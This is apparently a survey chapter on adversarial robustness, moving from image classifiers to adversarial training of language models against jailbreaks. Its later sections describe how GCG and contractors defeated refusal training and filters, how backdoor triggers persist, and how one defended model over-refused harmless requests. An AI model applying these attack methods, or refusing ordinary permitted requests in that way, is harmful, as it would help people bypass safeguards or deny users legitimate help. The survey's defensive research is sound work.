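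A distance measure that agreed perfectly with human judgement would remove the dilemma. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify an image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. They also show that ℓp distances do not match human judgement. In their ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as random noise that people can barely see. They cite earlier work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

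To measure the problem on MNIST, they altered test digits so that people would read them differently. Their program searched the training images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, for the one closest to the test image. It moved the test image towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

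| How the digit was altered | Success at ε = 0.3 | Success at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so carelessness does not explain the new labels.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the images that had changed class for people. On the program's images at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a PGD-trained network never did. These percentages come from only about twenty images, but networks trained at a range of budgets showed the same pattern. The networks agreed with people less often as the PGD training budget increased, and a network trained at ε = 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one.

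The most striking case was a network that other researchers had trained for provable guarantees. They had proved that, on 87% of test images, the network would give the correct label and no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter it. On the program's 100 images at ε = 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, which is wrong when the change to the image leads people to label it differently.

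The same problem affects the 2017 MNIST result. Attacks in the public challenge reduced that network's accuracy to 88% at ε = 0.3, but this figure counts the original label as correct regardless of what the perturbed image shows. If a person with an image editor can change about a quarter of the digits within that limit, and the network still gives all of them their original labels, its accuracy by human judgement is at most about 74%.

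Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the weakness, because MNIST's tidy, centred digits include few ambiguous shapes. Some features also predict the label in this dataset and survive large perturbations, even though they don't define the digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make networks rely less on such features by adding small rotations and shifts during training. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

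### Whether real attackers need small perturbations

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned the small perturbation budget by asking which real attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter has to preserve the content, but viewers will tolerate cropping or an added border. A spammer has to deliver a message but can compose the image from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything.

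Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attacker who is given an image at random and has to alter it undetectably, yet the rules in more than fifty papers on defences most closely matched that case. Few of those papers discussed a real threat at any length. Perhaps the most common example was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over instead, and that a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

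They also attacked the 2017 MNIST network without limiting the size of the perturbation. Changing only background pixels outside a narrow margin around the digit reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and caused an error after a median of six tries. People can still read the digits after either attack.

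The background changes were so large, in every norm, that a perturbation budget that included them would also include images of other digits. Enlarging the budget to protect against these changes would therefore require the model to give those images the wrong label, a problem that the invariance experiments later measured.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in part. He argued that errors on images close to ordinary ones matter for security when an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. He also defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might later help with security.

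### The small budget as a minimum test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow, answered the criticism in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They called the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but argued that a network that fails within it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A precise limit also lets other researchers refute a claim of robustness, which they can't do if the claim is only a vague promise of security.

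Carlini and colleagues gave reasons beyond security for looking for worst-case failures. A system that fails once in a billion cases has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, but a search for the worst case may find the failure. The search also reveals a difference from human vision that ordinary accuracy does not measure.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, likewise defend small-norm robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can formally define what people perceive as similar, so robustness to other changes has to build on norms. They acknowledge the objection that the threat model is too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because it assumes control over every pixel, which real attackers often lack.

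Robustness to small perturbations is a sound minimum test when the attacker controls the pixels, for example by uploading a file, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. The argument is weaker for a camera on a car, where the attacker has to paint or print something that works from many angles. The test also requires perturbations too small to change the correct label. Perturbations of 8/255 meet this condition for most CIFAR-10 images, but perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST can alter some digits enough that a good classifier should change its answer.

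Even where the test is fair, no CIFAR-10 network has come close to passing it on every image, and training for it lowers accuracy on clean images. That loss is hard to justify on security grounds if likely attackers would crop, cover or redraw the image instead. Gilmer and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about security, but the reply gives good reasons to keep the small budget as a research benchmark. The 2017 claim about secure networks needed a stronger inference, from robustness within a small budget to security in general. By 2019 Mądry had put his name to the statement that such robustness "does not imply robustness in more realistic threat models".

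## Attacks of a kind not seen in training

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but they reported in 2017 that it also resisted perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. They wrote that its accuracy was "quite good" even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which can alter a digit enough to confuse a person. If they had been right, training against one kind of perturbation would also have protected the network against another.

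ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks overlap only partly. An ℓ2 change of 4.5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, moves each pixel by 0.16, well within the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 used in training. But an ℓ2 change of the same size can also turn 20 black pixels completely white, and training included no such changes.

### How gradient attacks overestimated ℓ2 robustness

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the same network with many attacks and recorded the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The median ℓ2 size was 1.4, about the same as turning two black pixels white. The results from 2017 had implied a median above 5.

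The difference came from the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

| Attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step gradient attack | 13% | 88% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
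| Best attack for each image | 8% | 35% |

Schott and colleagues concluded that the PGD-trained network was as easy to fool in the ℓ2 norm as an undefended one. Their figures suggest it was slightly more robust, since the undefended network had a median adversarial perturbation of 1.1 and much lower accuracy at 1.5. Even so, most of the ℓ2 robustness reported for the PGD-trained network in 2017 was not real.

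The network did even worse when they measured robustness only by how many pixels an attacker has to change. Their Pointwise Attack adds random black and white pixels until the network makes a mistake, then restores the original pixels one at a time as long as the mistake remains. The attack had to change a median of four pixels to fool the PGD-trained network, compared with nine for the ordinarily trained one.

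### Pixel thresholding

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) traced the misleading ℓ2 results to the thresholds in the network's first layer. The layer's few active filters compute either ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7)), where x is a pixel value and α is a constant. The first kind outputs zero for any pixel below 0.3, and the second for any pixel below 0.7.

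Since most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can rarely switch a filter on or off. Within that budget, the loss is fairly flat but changes smoothly, and PGD can follow its gradient.

An ℓ2 attacker can push a few black pixels well past 0.3, which switches filters on and changes the output abruptly. But the filters' gradient is zero for every pixel below the threshold, so it gives the attacker almost no information about which black pixels to raise. The threshold does protect against ℓ∞ noise, but under the ℓ2 norm it mostly masks the gradient.

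Tramèr and Boneh measured the effect on their own copy of the network at an ℓ2 budget of 2. Gradient attacks left its accuracy at 78%, but the Boundary Attack cut it to 14%. On an ordinary network, the gradient attacks were stronger, leaving about 11% accuracy compared with 31% for the Boundary Attack.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network on ℓ2 perturbations, and it kept 71.8% accuracy under all their ℓ2 attacks combined. Surprisingly, it did worse against ℓ2 PGD than the ℓ∞-trained network did (74.7% versus 78.1%). Learning thresholds, as the ℓ∞-trained network had, would therefore have lowered the ℓ2 training loss further, and the ℓ2-trained network became robust only because it did not learn them. According to Tramèr and Boneh, Tsipras and colleagues had thought that training against strong gradient attacks does not cause gradient masking. The MNIST results fit that view under ℓ∞ attacks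 but not under attacks in other norms.

### Why ℓ∞ training can make things worse

A linear classifier shows why resistance to small changes in every pixel can conflict with resistance to large changes in a few pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 attacker, who is limited in the total change over all pixels, lowers the margin most by changing the pixels with the largest weights.

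Suppose one classifier has 784 weights of size 0.02 and another has only 20 non-zero weights, each of size 0.2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can remove 4.7 from the first classifier's margin and 1.2 from the second's. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, the attacker can change ten pixels by the full range, which removes 0.2 from the first margin and 2.0 from the second. ℓ∞ training therefore favours the second classifier, which is easier to attack through a handful of pixels.

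Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s using FGSM examples, which are the worst possible ℓ∞ perturbations for a linear model. The classifier withstood FGSM well, but setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to white made it no better than guessing. A classifier with ordinary training was robust to the changed pixels but vulnerable to FGSM. A third classifier, trained with a strong penalty on large weights instead of adversarial examples, resisted both attacks reasonably well.

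An attack on the 2017 MNIST network that exploits concentrated changes appeared within months of the network's release. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack called EAD, which looks for a perturbation δ that minimizes

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f is low when the network confidently gives a wrong label, and c and β are coefficients. The ℓ1 term favours changes concentrated in a few pixels. Sharma and Chen computed their perturbations on three undefended networks and transferred them to the PGD-trained one, so they didn't need its weights or gradients.

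On 1,000 test images, one setting of EAD succeeded 94.5% of the time with perturbations averaging 4.2 in ℓ2 size, less than the 4.5 that Mądry and colleagues had thought the network could withstand. Another setting, with smaller perturbations averaging 2.6, succeeded 39.9% of the time. PGD without its usual limit on perturbation size also transferred almost every time, but only with perturbations averaging 13.3.

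EAD breaks the rules of the public MNIST challenge because it typically changes some pixels by 0.8 or more. Sharma and Chen argued that the rules were flawed, since digits altered by EAD looked cleaner than PGD images with a similar maximum pixel change. They based this comparison on example images and did not ask other people to judge them.

Galloway and colleagues collected further failures of the MNIST network from work by several groups. Attackers could beat it by adding a constant to every pixel, by rotating the image 20 degrees before running an ordinary attack, or by flipping five random pixels. These small extensions of the threat model could make it do worse than an undefended network. Attackers could also start from random noise and construct images that showed nothing recognizable but that the CIFAR-10 network labelled with maximum confidence.

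### Rotations and shifts

Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly hardly changes how it looks to a person, but it can change almost every pixel value by a large amount. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, including Mądry, tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. An attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image. The table gives accuracy under the worst combination.

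| Network | Unmodified | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 98.7% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 80.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, PGD training made the network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts, and shifts account for nearly all of the difference. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference. When Engstrom and colleagues added ℓ∞ noise to the rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which also suggests that the two kinds of robustness are largely unrelated.

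Gradient attacks were poor at finding the worst rotation. Against the PGD-trained MNIST network, a 200-step gradient attack left 81.2% accuracy, while trying ten random combinations of angle and position left 51.2%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary, so a gradient attack easily gets stuck on one of them. Mądry and colleagues had found that nearly all the peaks within an ℓ∞ budget were about equally high, but this regularity comes from that set of perturbations and is not a general property of neural networks.

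Min-max training could also make models more robust to rotations and shifts, but it had to target them specifically. Engstrom and colleagues replaced PGD with a search that tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training image, then trained on the one with the highest loss. Accuracy under the full grid of rotations and shifts rose to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training with random rotations and shifts reached 58.9% on CIFAR-10.

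### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

Defenders cannot train against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for this situation in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks at a particular strength, mainly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, an elastic warping of the image, and four new ones. The JPEG attack perturbs the image in JPEG's compressed form. The Fog and Snow attacks add simulated weather in the most harmful pattern, and the Gabor attack covers the image with a striped noise texture.

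They scored each network by its total accuracy over six strengths of an attack, divided by the best accuracy that any training against that attack achieved. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its developers had known about the attack in advance. The last column of the table averages the scores for the ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks, which none of these networks saw in training.

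| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness clearly carried over between ℓ∞ and ℓ2. A network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 scored slightly higher against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks. This transfer is more convincing than the 2017 MNIST result, because MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and thresholds help a network much more on them than on photographs. But when the training budget was raised from 4/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points while the other two scores fell, a decline that testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have missed.

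Adversarial training tripled the average score even for attacks as different as snow, so Kang and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks seems too harsh. ℓ2 training, the best single method, gave substantial gains against every unforeseen attack except Fog, but it achieved only about half of what training against each specific attack could. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together doubled the computation and raised the best average score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

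Weak tests can make robustness appear to transfer to unseen kinds of attack better than it does. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist elastic warping well at low strengths, but its accuracy fell sharply at higher ones.

Networks also gained some of this robustness without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised an ordinary network's average unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training on about a billion images raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to only 19.0. A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* expanded the test to nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new, on the full ImageNet dataset.

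### Training on several kinds of perturbation at once

If robustness does not carry over, defenders can add more kinds of perturbation to the training. Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways of doing this. For each image, they ran a separate attack A₁ to Aₙ for each kind. The "max" method trains only on the result with the highest loss, and the "average" method trains on all of them:

max: min over θ of E [ maxₖ L(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ]

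average: min over θ of E [ (1/n) · Σₖ L(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ]

The max objective models an attacker who can choose the most damaging kind of perturbation for each image. It is the 2017 min-max problem with a larger set of allowed perturbations.

Before testing these methods, they proved that no classifier can do well against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on the simple task that Tsipras and colleagues had used. The task has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each shifted towards the label by only η. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse all the weak features, and an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong one.

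With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the ℓ∞ budget is 0.06. Reversing the strong feature takes a change of 2, about 33 times that budget, so the ℓ∞ attacker cannot do it. Reversing all the weak features would take a total change of 600, far beyond the ℓ1 attacker's budget. A classifier can therefore resist ℓ∞ attacks by relying on the strong feature, or ℓ1 attacks by relying on the weak ones.

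A classifier cannot resist both attacks. If the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an example labeled +1, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. If the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an example labeled −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so the more often it is right in one, the more often it is wrong in the other. The accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 100%, so they average 50%, which is no better than guessing.

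Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. A shift can move the strong feature to a position normally held by a weak one, which defeats a classifier that relies on the strong feature being in a fixed position.

Photographs are a less extreme case than this task. The table shows results for wide CIFAR-10 networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (half the usual value) and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8.

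| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack | Under the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two kinds of attack did not conflict, a single network could have reached 66.2% in the last column. The network trained on both fell about five points short. The shortfall was also about five points when ℓ∞ noise was combined with rotations and shifts. Training on ℓ1 attacks gave considerable robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, but training on ℓ∞ attacks gave little robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

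The networks trained on several kinds of perturbation classified every training image correctly under attack. Their errors on test images were therefore failures to generalize, as with the 2017 CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy under the worse of the two attacks for each image was close to accuracy under either attack alone, so most images were either safe from both attacks or vulnerable to both.

MNIST was harder, even though it is the simpler dataset. Separate networks, each trained on one type of attack, reached 91.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, but the best network trained on all three reached only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. This network had again learned thresholds, which blocked ℓ∞ noise and masked the gradients used to generate ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks during training. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks, which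 would take a lot of computation, or extending methods with provable guarantees.

Even the max method covers only attackers who use one kind of perturbation at a time. When the attacker could use part of the budget for a rotation and shift and the rest for ℓ∞ noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

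Training takes more computation with each added kind of perturbation, because every kind needs its own attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* merges the attacks into one. At each iteration, the merged attack tries a gradient step for every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This makes the inner search stronger, but the defender still has to list the norms in advance.

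### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid such a list by training against every change that looks small. They measured the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their rescaled internal activations in a neural network. In a study with human participants, this distance matched people's judgements of how noticeable a change was more closely than the usual norms did.

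The attacker looks for the perturbation within a fixed perceptual distance that raises the loss most, and the defender trains on the result, as in PGD training. This is still a min-max problem, but its set of perturbations is much closer to the one Mądry and colleagues had wanted. Projecting an image back into the set is harder because the set no longer has a simple shape.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class ImageNet subset against ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial, recolouring and JPEG attacks, none of which they had used in training. They reported more than double the accuracy of the next best model under the worst of the five attacks. This is the best evidence that a broader set can protect against attacks the defender did not foresee.

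The approach depends on how well the distance matches human vision, and the network that computes the distance can also be wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved that a perfect perceptual distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Defenders can still use an imperfect distance, but training then leaves out any change that people overlook but that is large by that measure.

### Worst-case results since 2023

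*MultiRobustBench* (2023), by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, is the most thorough comparison of defences against different kinds of attack. They tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including changes bounded by several norms, spatial changes and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. Newer defences were more robust than earlier ones on average across these 180 attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. The worst case is a severe test because it includes every attack at its highest strength, but a real attacker would also choose whatever works best.

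Some of the same researchers have since stopped trying to prepare for every attack in advance. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) start with a robust model and fine-tune it when a new attack appears. Fine-tuning alone weakens the model's resistance to earlier attacks, so they limit this effect by penalizing how far the attacks move the model's logits. The method shortens the time a model stays vulnerable to a new attack, but it can only be used after someone discovers the attack.

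### Noise, blur and fog without an attacker

Images also change without an attacker, for example through camera noise or bad weather. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training improves accuracy on images with random noise and many kinds of blur, but lowers it on images with fog or reduced contrast.

They attributed the pattern to how quickly each corruption varies across the image. Noise differs from one pixel to the next, and adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on such fine detail. Fog changes brightness gradually over large areas, so it does more harm to a network that relies more on broad patterns. This may also be why ℓ2 training substantially protected Kang and colleagues' networks against every unforeseen attack except Fog.

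### Whether these failures refute the 2017 claims

The ℓ2 claim about MNIST was wrong. Mądry and colleagues had tested it only with PGD. Their confidence in gradient attacks was justified for ℓ∞ perturbations but not for ℓ2 ones.

Mądry and colleagues limited their central guarantee to a stated set of perturbations, so an attack from outside that set doesn't contradict it. They called broader measures of visual similarity important future work. Schott and colleagues said that the network "overfits" the ℓ∞ norm, but Tramèr and Boneh called that description somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what it was trained to do.

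The forecast that PGD training would protect against all current kinds of attack holds only if every attacker stays within the set of perturbations used in training. Rotations and few-pixel changes were already known in 2017, and neither takes much skill. Robust optimization can cover them too, as Engstrom and colleagues showed for rotations, but adding one kind of attack has usually reduced accuracy somewhat on the others. A defender who wants a secure classifier therefore still has to decide what an attacker might do, which the min-max formulation took as given.

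## The same training applied to language models

Deciding in advance which attacks to defend against is even harder for developers of language models than for developers of image classifiers. A language model reads a prompt and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful reply anyway. Since 2022, several groups have tried to apply the min-max method to this problem, and each had to replace large parts of it.

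### What has to change

PGD changes pixel values by small amounts, but text consists of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed slightly. As Casper and colleagues point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), splitting text into tokens is not differentiable, so gradient methods cannot directly produce attacks on text. The alternative is to search among whole tokens, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

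Text also has no useful perturbation budget. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite can preserve it, so no simple distance measure can identify the prompts that mean the same thing.

The attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of a prompt. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) explain in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, that adversarial training for images makes a network smoother, so that similar inputs get the same answer. For language models, it has to restrict what the model writes, whatever the input.

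| Part of the problem | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | Each pixel value, by up to ε | The whole prompt |
| What the attacker maximizes | The loss on the true label | The probability of a harmful reply |
| What training rewards | The true label | A refusal |
| Extra training term | None | Loss on harmless requests |

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the new objective in a form close to this:

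x̂ = the prompt in B that maximizes log p(h | x̂)

min over θ of E [ −log p(r | x̂) + log p(h | x̂) ] + E [ −log p(a | q) ]

Here B is the set of prompts the attacker may use, h is a particular harmful reply, r is a refusal, and a is a good answer to a harmless question q. The first term trains the model to refuse, and the second trains it not to give the harmful reply. The third keeps the model useful, since without it the model could minimize the loss by refusing everything, much as the smallest MNIST networks gave every digit the same label under PGD training.

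The second term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it even when h is already rare. Cutting the probability of h from 1% to one in a million lowers the term from −4.6 to −13.8. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch the term off below a cutoff. Mazeika and colleagues instead use −log(1 − p(h | x̂)), which is only about 0.01 when the probability is 1% and cannot fall below 0.

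The objective includes only one harmful reply per request, but a model could give many others. Even solving the inner problem perfectly would therefore guarantee less than it does for images, where the loss covers every possible wrong label.

### Adversarial examples written by people

The first of these attempts set no perturbation budget and relied on people to solve the inner problem. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a Redwood Research project, proposed by Christiano, to build a system that continues a story without ever injuring a character. One model wrote a sentence to follow a three-sentence excerpt, and a classifier discarded the sentence if it seemed to describe an injury.

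Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed. They first worked unaided and later used a tool that used the classifier's gradients to find and highlight influential words, and also suggested replacements. Their work and machine-made paraphrases produced about 19,000 new training examples. People had to label these because no program could reliably recognise an injury.

After adversarial training, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Usefulness fell only slightly. The classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could generate another, and readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones.

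The failure rate on ordinary text didn't improve. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries in a random sample. Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the team "fell well short" of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to get a passage past the filter in which a character's eyes explode and the character dies instantly.

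Ziegler gave several reasons. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and the classifier was too small to fit them, while the 2017 CIFAR-10 network had fitted all of its training examples. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, whereas PGD training computes new examples for every update. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style, which would be similar to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016.

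### Optimized strings of text

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, put an automatic attack back inside the training loop. It uses a gradient-guided method called GCG to approximately solve the inner problem of finding a string of tokens that makes a given harmful reply likely.

One full GCG search took 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU, far too long to repeat for every example. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 strings. For each update, it draws eight, improves each with five search steps against the current weights, and trains on the results. "Free" adversarial training had saved time on images in a similar way, by carrying perturbations over from one batch to the next. Training a model with 7 billion weights still took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

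GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models then available. The gains were smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG. The model scored 6.0 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the defence.

That comparison understated the loss of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused the request "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and it had learned to refuse that grammatical form. Many standard benchmarks leave out the chat template, the formatting that surrounds a user's message in normal use, so a model can refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on them.

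### PGD on word embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be adjusted by small amounts. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses ten gradient steps to find a perturbation δᵢ to add to the embedding of each token. The ℓ2 norm of each perturbation is limited to ε, which was between 5% and 10% of the size of a typical embedding. The perturbed embeddings usually don't match any real word, so a user couldn't type them, but for training they only have to be a good substitute for attacks that a user could type.

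One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2 on the same hardware. Xhonneux and colleagues put the saving over a whole training run at a factor of 299. They assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the factor to about 75.

The substitute worked against the text attacks that Xhonneux and colleagues tried. On one model, an attack that rewrites prompts in natural language succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2, though they tested only 40 harmful requests. The model trained with CAT also refused far fewer harmless requests. They also tested CAPO, a variant of CAT that needs no separate set of harmless requests. Fine-tuning with CAPO but without attacks gave no extra robustness. Training with CAPO on one-step attacks worked about as well as training on ten-step attacks, without the collapse that one-step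 training often causes in image classifiers.

It isn't obvious why training a model to resist perturbed embeddings that match no real word should help against attacks made of real words. Fu and Wang (2026) give the first theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a much simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper limit on its error under attack, and the limit falls as the perturbations allowed in training grow. The limit also depends on the matrix that produces the embeddings, which should stretch all directions by similar amounts. Adding a penalty for uneven stretching gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six real language models. This supports the theory, although the proof doesn't cover anything as complex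 as a jailbreak.

### PGD on internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations rather than its inputs. Fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful capability without removing it. Perturbing the activations can bring the capability back, and training can then work against it directly.

Casper and colleagues had perturbed activations to make the desired reply less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead used PGD to make a specific harmful reply more likely. They perturbed only the prompt's activations, at four layers at once with a separate ℓ2 limit for each, and combined this with attacks on the embeddings. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. "Refusal training" in the table means ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals.

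| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless requests answered | Average success of six attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 100% | 19.6% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training with PGD on embeddings and activations | 61.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement, and PGD removes about two thirds of the remaining successful attacks. PGD training takes nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. By the same count, R2D2 takes over 6,500 times as much, although it used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as PGD training when measured. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand.

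They also used the method to remove backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training on prompts could strengthen a backdoor instead. Perturbing the activations can bring out the behaviour even when no one knows the trigger. This is close to Christiano's 2018 proposal to give the adversary access to a model's internal computation.

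### Robust image encoders

Some language models also accept images, and the original method can be applied to them with little change. Mazeika and colleagues found that PGD attacks on the image succeeded relatively often against such models.

Many of them get their vision from CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors that are close together when the two match. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduces FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder φ so that perturbed images keep the vectors that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean ones:

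min over φ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

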